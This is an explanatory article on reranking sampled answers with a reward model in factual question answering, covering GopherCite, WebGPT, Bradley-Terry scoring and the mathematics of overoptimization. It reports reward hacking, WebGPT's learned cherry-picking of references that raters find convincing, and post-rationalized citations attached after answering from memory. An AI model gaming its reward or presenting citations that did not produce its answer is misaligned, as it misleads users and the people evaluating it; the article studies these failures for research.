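# Reranking sampled answers with a reward model in factual question answering

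## How sampling, evidence and a reward model produce one answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same factual question can therefore produce different answers. One run might give the right year and cite a page that confirms it, while another gives the wrong year, or gives the right year but cites a page about something else. A system that shows its user a single answer has to choose among such runs, and showing whichever answer comes out first is usually a poor way to choose.

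Reranking, which many papers call best-of-n sampling, draws n candidate answers, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons between answers. In the systems covered here, each candidate also includes evidence, a passage or quotation meant to support it, and the reward model scores the answer and evidence together.

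Which answer is selected then depends on what the reward model has learned to score highly. People may choose an answer because its evidence shows that it is correct, or because it is well written and sounds confident. The reward model learns from both kinds of choice, and the comparisons alone do not record the reason for each one.

### From one question to sixty-four candidates

GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind, combines sampling, evidence and a reward model to produce an answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues describe it in detail in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They built it on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

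At run time, GopherCite forwards the user's question, unchanged, to Google Search and takes the top K pages. It then runs the language model N times, with N larger than K, cycling through the pages in order and putting one page in each run's context. Each context includes as much of its page as fits. With eight pages and 64 runs, every page yields eight candidates. The candidates therefore differ in their sources as well as through random sampling, and choosing an answer also chooses its source, which is the only way GopherCite sorts good websites from bad ones.

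Each candidate is a single string containing a claim, a page title and a quotation from that page, with fixed symbols marking where each part begins and ends. These symbols let the software force the quotation to be verbatim. The model can choose any token while writing the claim, but once it opens a quotation, the software allows only tokens that begin, continue or close a stretch of text from the page. Even without this constraint, the fine-tuned model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time on questions it had not trained on. The constraint prevents invented quotations if the software works as designed, though Menick and colleagues call theirs a prototype. It guarantees only that the quoted words appear on the page, so a verbatim quotation can still be irrelevant.

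The reward model then scores all N pairs of claim and quotation, and the system shows the user the pair with the highest score. If that score falls below a preset threshold, the system can reply "I don't know" instead.

### The claim comes first

The order inside the string has a consequence that is easy to overlook. A language model writes from left to right, so GopherCite's format splits the probability of a candidate like this:

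P(answer, evidence | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(evidence | answer, question, pages)

The model writes the claim first, then generates the quotation that best continues it. If nothing on the page establishes the claim, the model still has to quote something, because it cannot go back and change the claim. The page is in the context during both steps, so the claim may well derive from it, but the format doesn't ensure this. Menick and colleagues separated the claim from the evidence further when they created some of their early training examples. They had the model write only the claim, then used a mechanical text match to pick the most similar fragment of the page as evidence.

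OpenAI's WebGPT gathers evidence before it writes an answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues explain in *WebGPT* that the model browses the web through text commands, one of which saves an extract from the current page. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved extracts and composes an answer from them. The evidence can therefore shape the answer, but it may still be one-sided, because the model also chooses which extracts to save. Nakano and colleagues concede that their training rewards the model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing.

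Recent papers still test claim-first designs. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses two as baselines. One drafts the whole answer and then retrieves documents to fit it, and the other writes each claim and then its evidence under constrained decoding. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citations that a model writes along with the answer against citations that it adds or verifies after drafting. They found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often the citations are correct. They recommend starting with citation after drafting for high-stakes uses and reserving the one-pass method for tasks such as strict claim verification, where precision matters most.

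### How people's choices become a score

To train GopherCite's reward model, Menick and colleagues showed paid raters a question with two candidate answers, each split into a claim and its quotation. The raters ticked whether each claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then picked the candidate they preferred. If only one candidate earned both ticks, the instructions required raters to prefer it. Otherwise raters made their own choice, with hints to favor answers that were more helpful, took less reading, or sounded "natural" because their English was more fluent. The preference label therefore mixes support with unrelated qualities, and fluency and brevity may well decide between two candidates that a rater believes are supported.

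Turning such choices into a score takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training from human feedback, derives it in a few lines. Suppose every answer has some positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their joint strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network outputs any real number, positive or negative, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

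P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a gap of one point, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues interpret their scores this way. The expected win rate is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% for a gap of two points, and 95% for a gap of three.

The network learns to score answers from human comparisons. For each comparison, it scores both answers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, which leads to a stronger correction. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict the raters' choices.

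Strictly speaking, differences in score predict only which answer raters would prefer. A one-point lead for A means that roughly 73 raters in 100 would pick it, not that A is 73% likely to be supported or true. Scores also have no natural zero. The two answers in a training pair always share a question, so adding 5 to every score on just one question would not change the loss. Going by the formula, a score of 2 therefore need not mean the same thing on two different questions. Menick and colleagues nonetheless found that a single threshold for "I don't know" worked well across questions. Their reward model was also trained to predict whether raters would tick both boxes for a candidate, which may have helped.

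They also tried to make the reward model take evidence into account. They created 5,817 of its 33,242 training comparisons from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which human labellers had marked claims as supported or refuted. Some of these comparisons pair an answer and a genuine quotation with the same answer and random sentences instead of the quotation. Such pairs should teach a reward model to give irrelevant quotations lower scores, but they probably help less with a relevant quotation that supports most of a claim and leaves out a detail.

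GopherCite's reward model receives the question, the claim and the chosen quotation, but never the full page, and no amount of such training can remove this limit. Menick and colleagues designed it this way so that the reward model would score answers from the same material as the human raters whose choices it imitates. The raters saw the quotation and the page title, and were told not to look anything up. Suppose a page says, "Guidebooks have repeated one story for decades. The castle burned down in 1702. Parish records show no such fire." A candidate that quotes only the middle sentence would be verbatim and on topic but misleading, and nothing given to the raters or the reward model would reveal that.

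### Other things to do with the same score

Reranking leaves the language model unchanged and uses extra computation at answer time, with up to 64 runs for one reply. Reinforcement learning uses extra computation beforehand to adjust the language model's weights until ordinary single answers score highly, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Both methods optimize for the same score, and too much of either can make quality by any other measure stop rising or fall, which researchers call overoptimization. Reranking beat reinforcement learning in Nakano and colleagues' tests, and they suggest some possible reasons. Having many attempts may help, and reranking can compare what different browsing sessions found once they have finished. Their reward model had also trained mostly on answers from models without reinforcement learning, so it may have been less prone to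 overrating answers of that sort. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's samples more alike, which leaves less to choose from if one then reranks them.

Selection by a learned score remains in use, though companies publish little about the details. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it wrote that its researchers were experimenting with several parallel lines of thought per question. According to Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, they picked one by majority vote, by a second model's check or by a learned scoring function. This was research, and customers may not get the same thing. Learned scores are also used to make training data. Lambert describes generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, keeping those with the highest scores, and fine-tuning the model on them. He calls this rejection sampling and reserves "best-of-N"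 for selection at answer time, while Nakano and colleagues use both names for the latter. The distinction matters because if a reward model scores some feature of answers wrongly, selection at answer time spoils one reply, whereas selection of training data can build the fault into the next model.

### Supported, plausible and true

An answer is plausible if it is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. It is supported if the evidence shown establishes the whole answer, so a quotation that covers only four of an answer's five details does not support it. It is true if it is correct about the world, whatever the evidence contains.

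Suppose someone asks what year the lighthouse at Carrow Point (an invented place) first shone, and the correct answer is 1871. One candidate answer is "1817", with a quotation from a tourist page that swapped two digits: "The Carrow Point light first shone in 1817." This answer is plausible and supported but false. A second candidate is "1871", with the quotation "The tower is 31 metres tall". It is plausible and true but unsupported. A third candidate is "The tower is 31 metres tall", with that same quotation. It is true and fully supported but does not answer the question.

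When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation backed this claim, and raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

GopherCite's definition of "supported" overlaps slightly with truth, because a rater's tick depends partly on what that rater already knows. Menick and colleagues told raters to withhold the tick if they knew the answer was false, and to assume that Wikipedia, which the instructions name as the source of the quotations, is always correct.

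### Backed by a quotation, or produced by it

A quotation can establish that an answer is correct even if it played no part in producing the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from the retrieved page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a page that agrees. The reader sees the same output in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it (many other papers use "faithful" for support alone). They use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model answers from memory and then attaches a supporting page.

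To see how often citations follow surface wording, they used answers from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the model had judged that document relevant but not cited it, the new answer cited it in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for random documents.

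The 57% figure should not be generalized far beyond that experiment, because Wallat and colleagues calculated it only over reruns in which the old statement reappeared, and they tested one model on one dataset. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a model with 7 billion parameters, counted every rerun and added a control with no pasted phrase. For relevant but uncited passages, they found rates of 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions about Wikipedia material, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on web text. The control rate for these passages was zero, so the control does not explain the drop from 57%. The drop could come from the model, the way of choosing the phrase or the counting rule, which all changed at once. The control did matter for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. By a loose count, the model cited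 these in 79 to 90% of cases after the pasting, but it cited them in 100% of cases without it, so the high rate does not show that the pasting caused the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable explanation. Once the phrase is in the passage, the passage contains the words of the claim, so a model instructed to answer from the passages could legitimately cite it. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this applies, but their experiments show that a few copied words can be enough to move a citation. Rewarding correct answers did not help either. Three search agents rewarded in training for matching an answer key moved their citations about as readily as the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

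Reranking cannot directly ensure that the model drew its answer from the page it quotes, because a reward model scores only the text, which is the same whether or not the model used the page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes the same observation and therefore examines the model's internal activations. Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to ensure that the quotation is the reason for the claim. A reader who only wants to know whether the quotation establishes the answer does not need to know how the model arrived at it. The difference matters when the page is right and the model's memory is wrong, because a model that answers from memory will give the wrong answer and then quote whatever comes closest to supporting it.

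### Four candidates and their scores

Suppose a user asks why the town of Marrow Bay closed its tram line. The town, the quotations and the scores are invented. One retrieved page contains the accurate sentence "In 1936 the council closed the tramway, as repairs to the track had become too expensive". Passenger numbers were rising at the time.

| Candidate | Quotation | Plausible | Supported | True | Score |
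|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Because track repairs had become too expensive." | The sentence about 1936 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.1 |
| B. "The council closed the line in 1936, when track repairs had become too expensive and most passengers had already switched to buses." | The sentence about 1936 | Yes | No | No | 1.9 |
| C. "A fire at the depot put an end to it." | "Fire damaged the tram depot in 1929." | Yes | No | No | −0.4 |
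| D. "The line closed in 1936." | The sentence about 1936 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |

The system returns B, the fullest and best-written answer. Most of B matches the quotation, but its claim that passengers switched to buses is unsupported. B scores 0.8 points higher than A, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 69% of raters would prefer B to A.

Under GopherCite's rule, though, a rater who noticed the buses would have to choose A, the only candidate that earns both ticks. The error could come from the raters or from the reward model. Raters may tend to miss details like the buses, and the reward model may have learned their habits accurately. Or they may catch such details, and the reward model has failed to learn to do the same. More training data of the same kind could fix the second problem but not the first.

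B alone does not show that reranking does harm. A single random draw from these four answers would return the fire or the bare date half the time, and the reward model correctly ranks both below A. If the model had not sampled B, reranking would have picked A, the best answer available. Reranking improves support overall if it replaces answers like C with answers like A more often than it replaces answers like A with answers like B. The scores here are invented, so they cannot show how often each happens. Studies need to test whether, as a system chooses from more candidates, its answers are more often established by their evidence or only more often preferred. Asking people which answer they like better is not enough to answer this, because raters who overlook the buses when they label the training data are likely to overlook them again in the trial.

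## What mathematics says about picking the highest score

Suppose a model draws 64 answers to one question, all equally well supported, and the reward model's scores for them differ only by random error. Reranking then returns the answer with the largest error in its favour, which scores far above average even though it is no better supported than the rest. If the answers do differ in support, the winner usually wins partly because of its support and partly because of a lucky error, so its score still overstates how good it is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

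Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the overstatement. It applies when the score is quality plus an independent error and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Measuring everything from the average,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and scoring error vary equally, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better than average. The score overstates the answer's quality, but the answer is still a better choice than one drawn at random. Halving every score's distance from the average would remove the overstatement without changing the ranking, so the same answer would be chosen.

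### When fluency competes with support

The normal distribution also shows how much support reranking adds. The highest of n independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Each standard deviation of score predicts a gain in support equal to the correlation between the two, so

expected gain in support = correlation(support, score) × expected maximum of n draws.

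Now suppose that score = 0.5 × support + 1.0 × fluency, where support and fluency each have a variance of one. Let c be the correlation between support and fluency among the candidates for one question. The covariance of support with the score is 0.5 + c, and the variance of the score is 0.25 + 1 + c, which gives

correlation(support, score) = (0.5 + c) / √(1.25 + c).

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its support plus twice its fluency, where the two are jointly normal and each has a standard deviation of 1. If support and fluency are uncorrelated, the correlation between score and support is 0.447, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers raises support by about 1.05 standard deviations on average. If the correlation between support and fluency is −0.6, the correlation between score and support is −0.124, and picking the highest-scoring answer lowers support by about 0.29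 standard deviations on average.

| Correlation of support and fluency | Change in support, n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.66 | +1.14 | +1.50 |
| 0 | +0.46 | +0.79 | +1.05 |
| −0.3 | +0.21 | +0.36 | +0.48 |
| −0.6 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.29 |

The reward model is the same in every row and always gives support a positive weight. In the last row, the most fluent candidates are so often poorly supported that selecting for fluency lowers support by more than the 0.5 weight on support raises it. Fluency rises by about two standard deviations. Selection starts to lower support when the correlation between fluency and support falls below −0.5, or in general below minus the weight on support divided by the weight on fluency.

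Reranking only compares answers to the same question, so the correlation that matters is the one within that question's samples. The correlation over a whole dataset can be misleading. It may be positive because easy questions produce answers that are both fluent and supported, while hard ones produce answers that are neither. But within one hard question, the smoothest answers may be those that fill gaps in the evidence with invented claims, such as the one about buses in the Marrow Bay example. The same reward model could then improve support on some questions and reduce it on others.

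### Why the gain can turn into a loss

In every row of the table, support either only rises or only falls as n grows, because the expected maximum increases with n while the correlation stays fixed. Gao and colleagues make the same point about independent normal errors. But quality rose and then fell in their experiments, so some other kind of error must have been involved. They mainly suspect that heavy selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

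If all the answers a model might give are ranked from lowest to highest score, the best-scoring of n sampled answers falls on average at the 80th percentile for n = 4, the 94th for n = 16 and the 98.5th for n = 64. If answers become better supported up to the 95th percentile and support drops sharply after it, picking the highest score from a few samples gives a better-supported answer, but sampling many makes the result worse.

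A small fault is enough to cause this. Suppose a reward model ranks every supported answer above every unsupported one, except that 1 answer in 100 is a polished fabrication that it scores above everything else. Of the rest, 30% are supported. The highest-scoring of n sampled answers is supported if the sample contains no fabrication and at least one supported answer, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.693^n.

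| Candidates drawn | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is supported | 30% | 73% | 88% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

The first few draws make it likely that the sample contains a supported answer, and draws beyond about the tenth raise that likelihood little. Each of these later draws mostly adds another chance that the sample includes a fabricated answer.

Khalaf and colleagues claim, in a theorem, that as n grows, expected quality can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. For example, write u for the score percentile as a fraction, and suppose average support has slope 1 + 4 ln u + 2.5 (ln u)² in u. Best-of-2 then beats both a single draw and best-of-4, but best-of-8 beats best-of-2. The conclusion does hold if average support changes direction at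 most once as the percentile increases. Without knowing that, an engineer who finds a peak at some n cannot rule out a higher one at a larger n.

### A guarantee that runs out

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering. Their result does not require normal distributions. It assumes that quality and score both lie between zero and some maximum, and that the candidates are independent draws from one model. Two numbers then describe a question:

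- The reward model's error, ε, is the square root of the average squared gap between score and quality, taken over the model's ordinary answers to that question.
- Coverage, C, measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the model does. If the better policy always gives one particular answer and the model gives it once in 20 draws, C is 20.

With a maximum of 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they prove that

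shortfall ≤ C / n + ε√n, once n is somewhat larger than C.

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. The best number of candidates, n, is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which is larger when the reward model is more accurate.

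The fabrication example shows how weak this protection can be. If the fabrications score 1 and the supported answers just under 1, the average squared error is about 0.01, so ε is 0.1. Although an error this low suggests an excellent reward model, ε√n is 0.8 at 64 draws. At 100 draws it reaches 1, the whole scale, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The average error stays low because the fault affects only 1% of ordinary answers, but picking the highest score favors exactly those answers.

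Huang and colleagues also prove that a better analysis could not remove the difficulty, because for any sufficiently large n they can construct a case in which best-of-n loses about ε√n. In other cases they construct, no choice of n brings the loss below roughly ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for the best possible method is proportional to ε. With ε at 0.01, that is about 0.05 against 0.01. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes close to the limit under a stricter condition, which caps how much more often the better policy gives any single answer. Huang and colleagues propose more cautious selection rules for the remaining cases, as do Yu, Wu and Block (2026) in *From Curiosity to Caution*.

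These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do far better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults, which would make their bounds pessimistic. Whoever applies the theorem must also decide what "quality" means, since it can be any bounded property and ε depends on the choice. A reward model that predicts human preferences perfectly has zero error if quality means being preferred, but ε could be large if quality means being supported, because every point awarded for fluency would then count towards the error.

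### Errors with heavy tails

Rare fabrications can spoil the top of the ranking, and so can scoring errors that are usually modest but occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the effect of heavy-tailed errors when a score is the sum of quality and error. Most of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, but it also analyses a rule that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. This rule is close to reranking, since drawing more candidates raises the score needed to win.

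They prove two opposite results for this rule, both assuming that error is independent of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than quality has, raising the threshold eventually brings expected quality back to that of an unselected answer. If larger errors become rarer faster than exponentially, as they do under a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

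Support does have an upper limit, but a yes-or-no version makes the reason easier to see. Give supported answers 1 point and unsupported answers 0, then add an independent error. A supported answer needs an error above t − 1 to score above t, and an unsupported one needs an error above t. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer scoring above t is supported are

original odds × P(error > t − 1) / P(error > t).

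With normal errors, the fraction at the end grows without limit as t rises, because an error one point larger becomes ever less likely by comparison. With heavy-tailed errors like those in the theorem, it approaches 1, because an error above 100 points is almost as likely as one above 99. The one point that support adds then makes hardly any difference. In the table, 30% of the initial answers are supported. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors exceed x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1.

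| Answers scoring above | Supported, normal errors | Supported, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 4 | 95% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 35% |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers typically scores about 10, so most of the improvement from choosing among a few answers is lost. The share of chosen answers that are supported falls back towards the starting 30%. It falls below 30% only if there is a further problem, such as errors that favour unsupported answers.

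Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion, to see which case is more realistic. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Neither test involved answers with quoted evidence, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about that of errors.

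The reassuring theorem about light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. In their example, quality is normally distributed and errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers within one standard deviation of average quality get any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large errors, and in the limit selection doesn't improve quality. Something similar could happen when answers quote evidence, if a reward model scores short, exact answers consistently but is erratic on longer ones that go somewhat beyond their quotation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

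### How far selection can move a model

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the answers away from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more often the system gives it after selection than before, then average over the answers that the system now gives. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

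log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats, at n = 64. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula for the divergence between best-of-n selection and the original model is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double how often the better output appears, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when a sample is very unlikely to contain repeated answers. This may be true of long answers but is doubtful for short factual ones, where a model may write the same year with the same quotation many times. The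 result also assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it does not strictly cover GopherCite, which rotates through several web pages.

Best-of-n also cannot make any particular answer more than n times as common as it is among single samples. A fabrication that the model writes once in 10,000 samples will appear in at most 64 of 10,000 replies at n = 64. This bound limits the damage from very rare errors but offers little protection against one that affects 1 answer in 100.

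The divergence does not show whether selection improves the answers. Returning the lowest-scoring answer would give the same 3.17 nats, and so would ranking answers by an arbitrary number computed from their text. Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result for reinforcement learning. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and still reach an arbitrarily high score with no gain in quality. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer's win rate against an ordinary one is at most n/(n + 1), or 98.5% for 64 draws, but this win rate is measured with the same score used to select the answer.

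### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

A system can test each candidate for support and return the first that passes, instead of ranking them. Suppose 30% of samples are supported, and the checker accepts 90% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 27 supported answers and 14 unsupported ones, so about 66% of accepted answers (27/41) are supported. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes, from 41% after one draw to 88% after four, but the share of accepted answers that are supported stays the same.

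A checker that accepted every supported answer would raise the ceiling only to 68%, while one that halved the rate of false acceptances to 10% would raise it to 79%. A graded score has no such fixed ceiling, because a system with more candidates can also set a higher threshold. As the tail calculations show, however, a higher threshold helps only if the highest scores remain informative.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the general argument and test it on computer code. They checked solutions with the standard tests for each programming task, then used a much larger set of tests to find incorrect solutions that had passed. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. So if a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted solutions, the weak model cannot catch up by making more attempts.

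They also found that false acceptances became more common with more attempts. This happens even though the draws are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass early, and the system keeps trying on the hard ones, where a larger share of accepted answers is wrong.

The same thing can happen with questions. With the same checker, suppose the model's answers are supported 60% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. An accepted answer is then supported 87% of the time on easy questions but only 33% of the time on hard ones. With one draw per question, 71% of accepted answers are supported, because most of them come from easy questions. After three rejections, there is an 88% chance that the question is hard. With unlimited draws, every question gets an accepted answer, and the supported share drops to 60%.

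This raises the share of users who get a supported answer from 32% to 60%, but many more also get an unsupported one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If an unsupported answer does as much harm as a supported one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after three draws and reply "I don't know". In their coding tests, Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that five attempts or fewer were best for all four models when an error did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good. Their checkers never rejected correct code, but a real support checker could both reject supported answers and accept unsupported ones.

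### What someone has to measure

None of these results shows whether reranking improves support in an actual system. The correlations, tails and acceptance rates in the worked examples are invented, and modest changes to them turn a large gain into a loss. Finding the real values requires drawing many candidates for each of many questions, judging each candidate's support without using the reward model's score, and measuring how support changes with the score within each question. The top few percent of candidates by score need the most attention, because the winners of 64 draws come from that group and a random sample of answers contains very few of them.

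## Trials in which people rated the chosen answers

In trials of OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), people compared or rated answers produced with and without reranking. These early systems were built on GPT-3 and Gopher, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the percentages below don't show how well current systems answer questions. The difference between one sample and many is more likely to hold today, because both conditions used the same language model.

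### What WebGPT's labelers preferred

Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, 98% of them to questions from ELI5, a dataset taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Fifty-six contractors labelled the answers, and five of them supplied about half of the project's data, so the way a few people judged answers may have strongly influenced the reward model.

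Each comparison took about ten minutes. Labelers could mark how well the references supported each claim and how trustworthy each reference was, and then they gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, the detailed steps were required in only one comparison in ten. The guidance for the verdict listed unsupported information as the first consideration, whether the answer addressed the core question as the second, and coherence as the fourth. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on the verdict alone. Training it to predict some of the detailed labels as well did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

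Labelers compared single answers from the 175-billion-parameter model with the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the same model. They preferred the reranked answer 68% of the time, with ties counting as half. A version trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model beat the same baseline only 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 68% corresponds to a gap of 0.75 points and 58% to a gap of 0.32, so the gain from reranking was more than twice as large. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking gave little benefit over reranking alone.

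Disagreement between labelers pulls win rates towards 50%. Two WebGPT labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, each labeler would have sided with the majority view about 84% of the time, so a system that gave the better answer to every question would win only about 84% of votes. Under the same simplifying assumption, a win rate of 68% means that the reranked answer was better, by the labelers' standards, on about three questions in four.

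The choice of baseline also affects these figures. Nakano and colleagues found that tuning the plain model's training time and sampling temperature alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Whether the preferred answers were more accurate

The 68% measures overall preference. Nakano and colleagues assessed accuracy separately when they compared their best-of-64 system with the human demonstrators, who had used the same browser to write the answers the model learned to copy. Labelers preferred the system's answers 56% of the time but rated the two about equal in factual accuracy. OpenAI reported the same when it announced WebGPT. As far as the labelers could tell, the system's lead came mostly from something other than accuracy.

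"Factual accuracy" in this comparison was close to what this subject calls support. Nakano and colleagues asked labelers whether each claim was common knowledge or was backed by a reliable reference, but did not require them to research the answers.

Labelers may also have missed many errors. Nakano and colleagues believed WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. WebGPT's mistakes were typically slips in paraphrasing or combining sources, which are as easy to overlook as the buses in the Marrow Bay example.

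In another test, new contractors compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. This was closer to an independent measure because the contractors had not seen the detailed criteria, and their short instructions asked them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. But Nakano and colleagues had removed the references from WebGPT's answers, so the contractors could not rate how well sources supported the claims. The test also compared the whole system with Reddit, so it did not isolate the effect of choosing from 64 samples instead of using one. Nakano and colleagues considered this test less meaningful than the comparison with demonstrators, partly because many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort replies.

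Nakano and colleagues also saw early signs of cherry-picked references in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive. Reranking could make this worse, because 64 browsing sessions give the model 64 chances to find a page that supports a false assumption, and a labeler who sees only the chosen extracts cannot know what the other pages contained. OpenAI added that citations make answers seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors.

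### How GopherCite's raters judged support

GopherCite's trial gives more direct evidence about support, because raters judged whether each answer was supported. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters, a fortieth the size of the model that wrote the answers. More than half of its 33,242 training pairs came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries that usually have short answers. Only 16% came from ELI5, where answers are longer and less often copied from a page.

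Menick and colleagues chose raters by having candidates judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. In the first round, 24 of 100 people agreed with the researchers often enough to join, and the pool eventually reached 113. These people supplied all the human training data and rated the answers in the Natural Questions test. Entirely new raters judged the ELI5 answers. Several people rated each answer, the majority decided, and a tied vote counted as a failure.

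Raters had to follow the rule "You should only use information from this app." To tick "supported", a rater had to find the evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". This standard is demanding because it covers the whole answer, but it only requires the rater to be convinced, and a quotation can convince a reader without establishing the claim. The last hint for close choices was that "'Natural' answers which more fluently use English are better."

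The table gives the share of answers that raters found both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, single answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement-learned model, single answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
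| Reinforcement-learned model, reranked | 74.8% ± 6.7 (best-of-64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (best-of-16) |

For the supervised model, reranking raised the number of good answers from 58 to 92 on Natural Questions and from 44 to 70 on ELI5. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain, since the differences are about 5 and 3.4 times their standard errors, even if one ignores that both conditions used the same questions. The ELI5 gain is smaller but deserves at least as much weight, because the people who confirmed it were not those whose choices trained the reward model.

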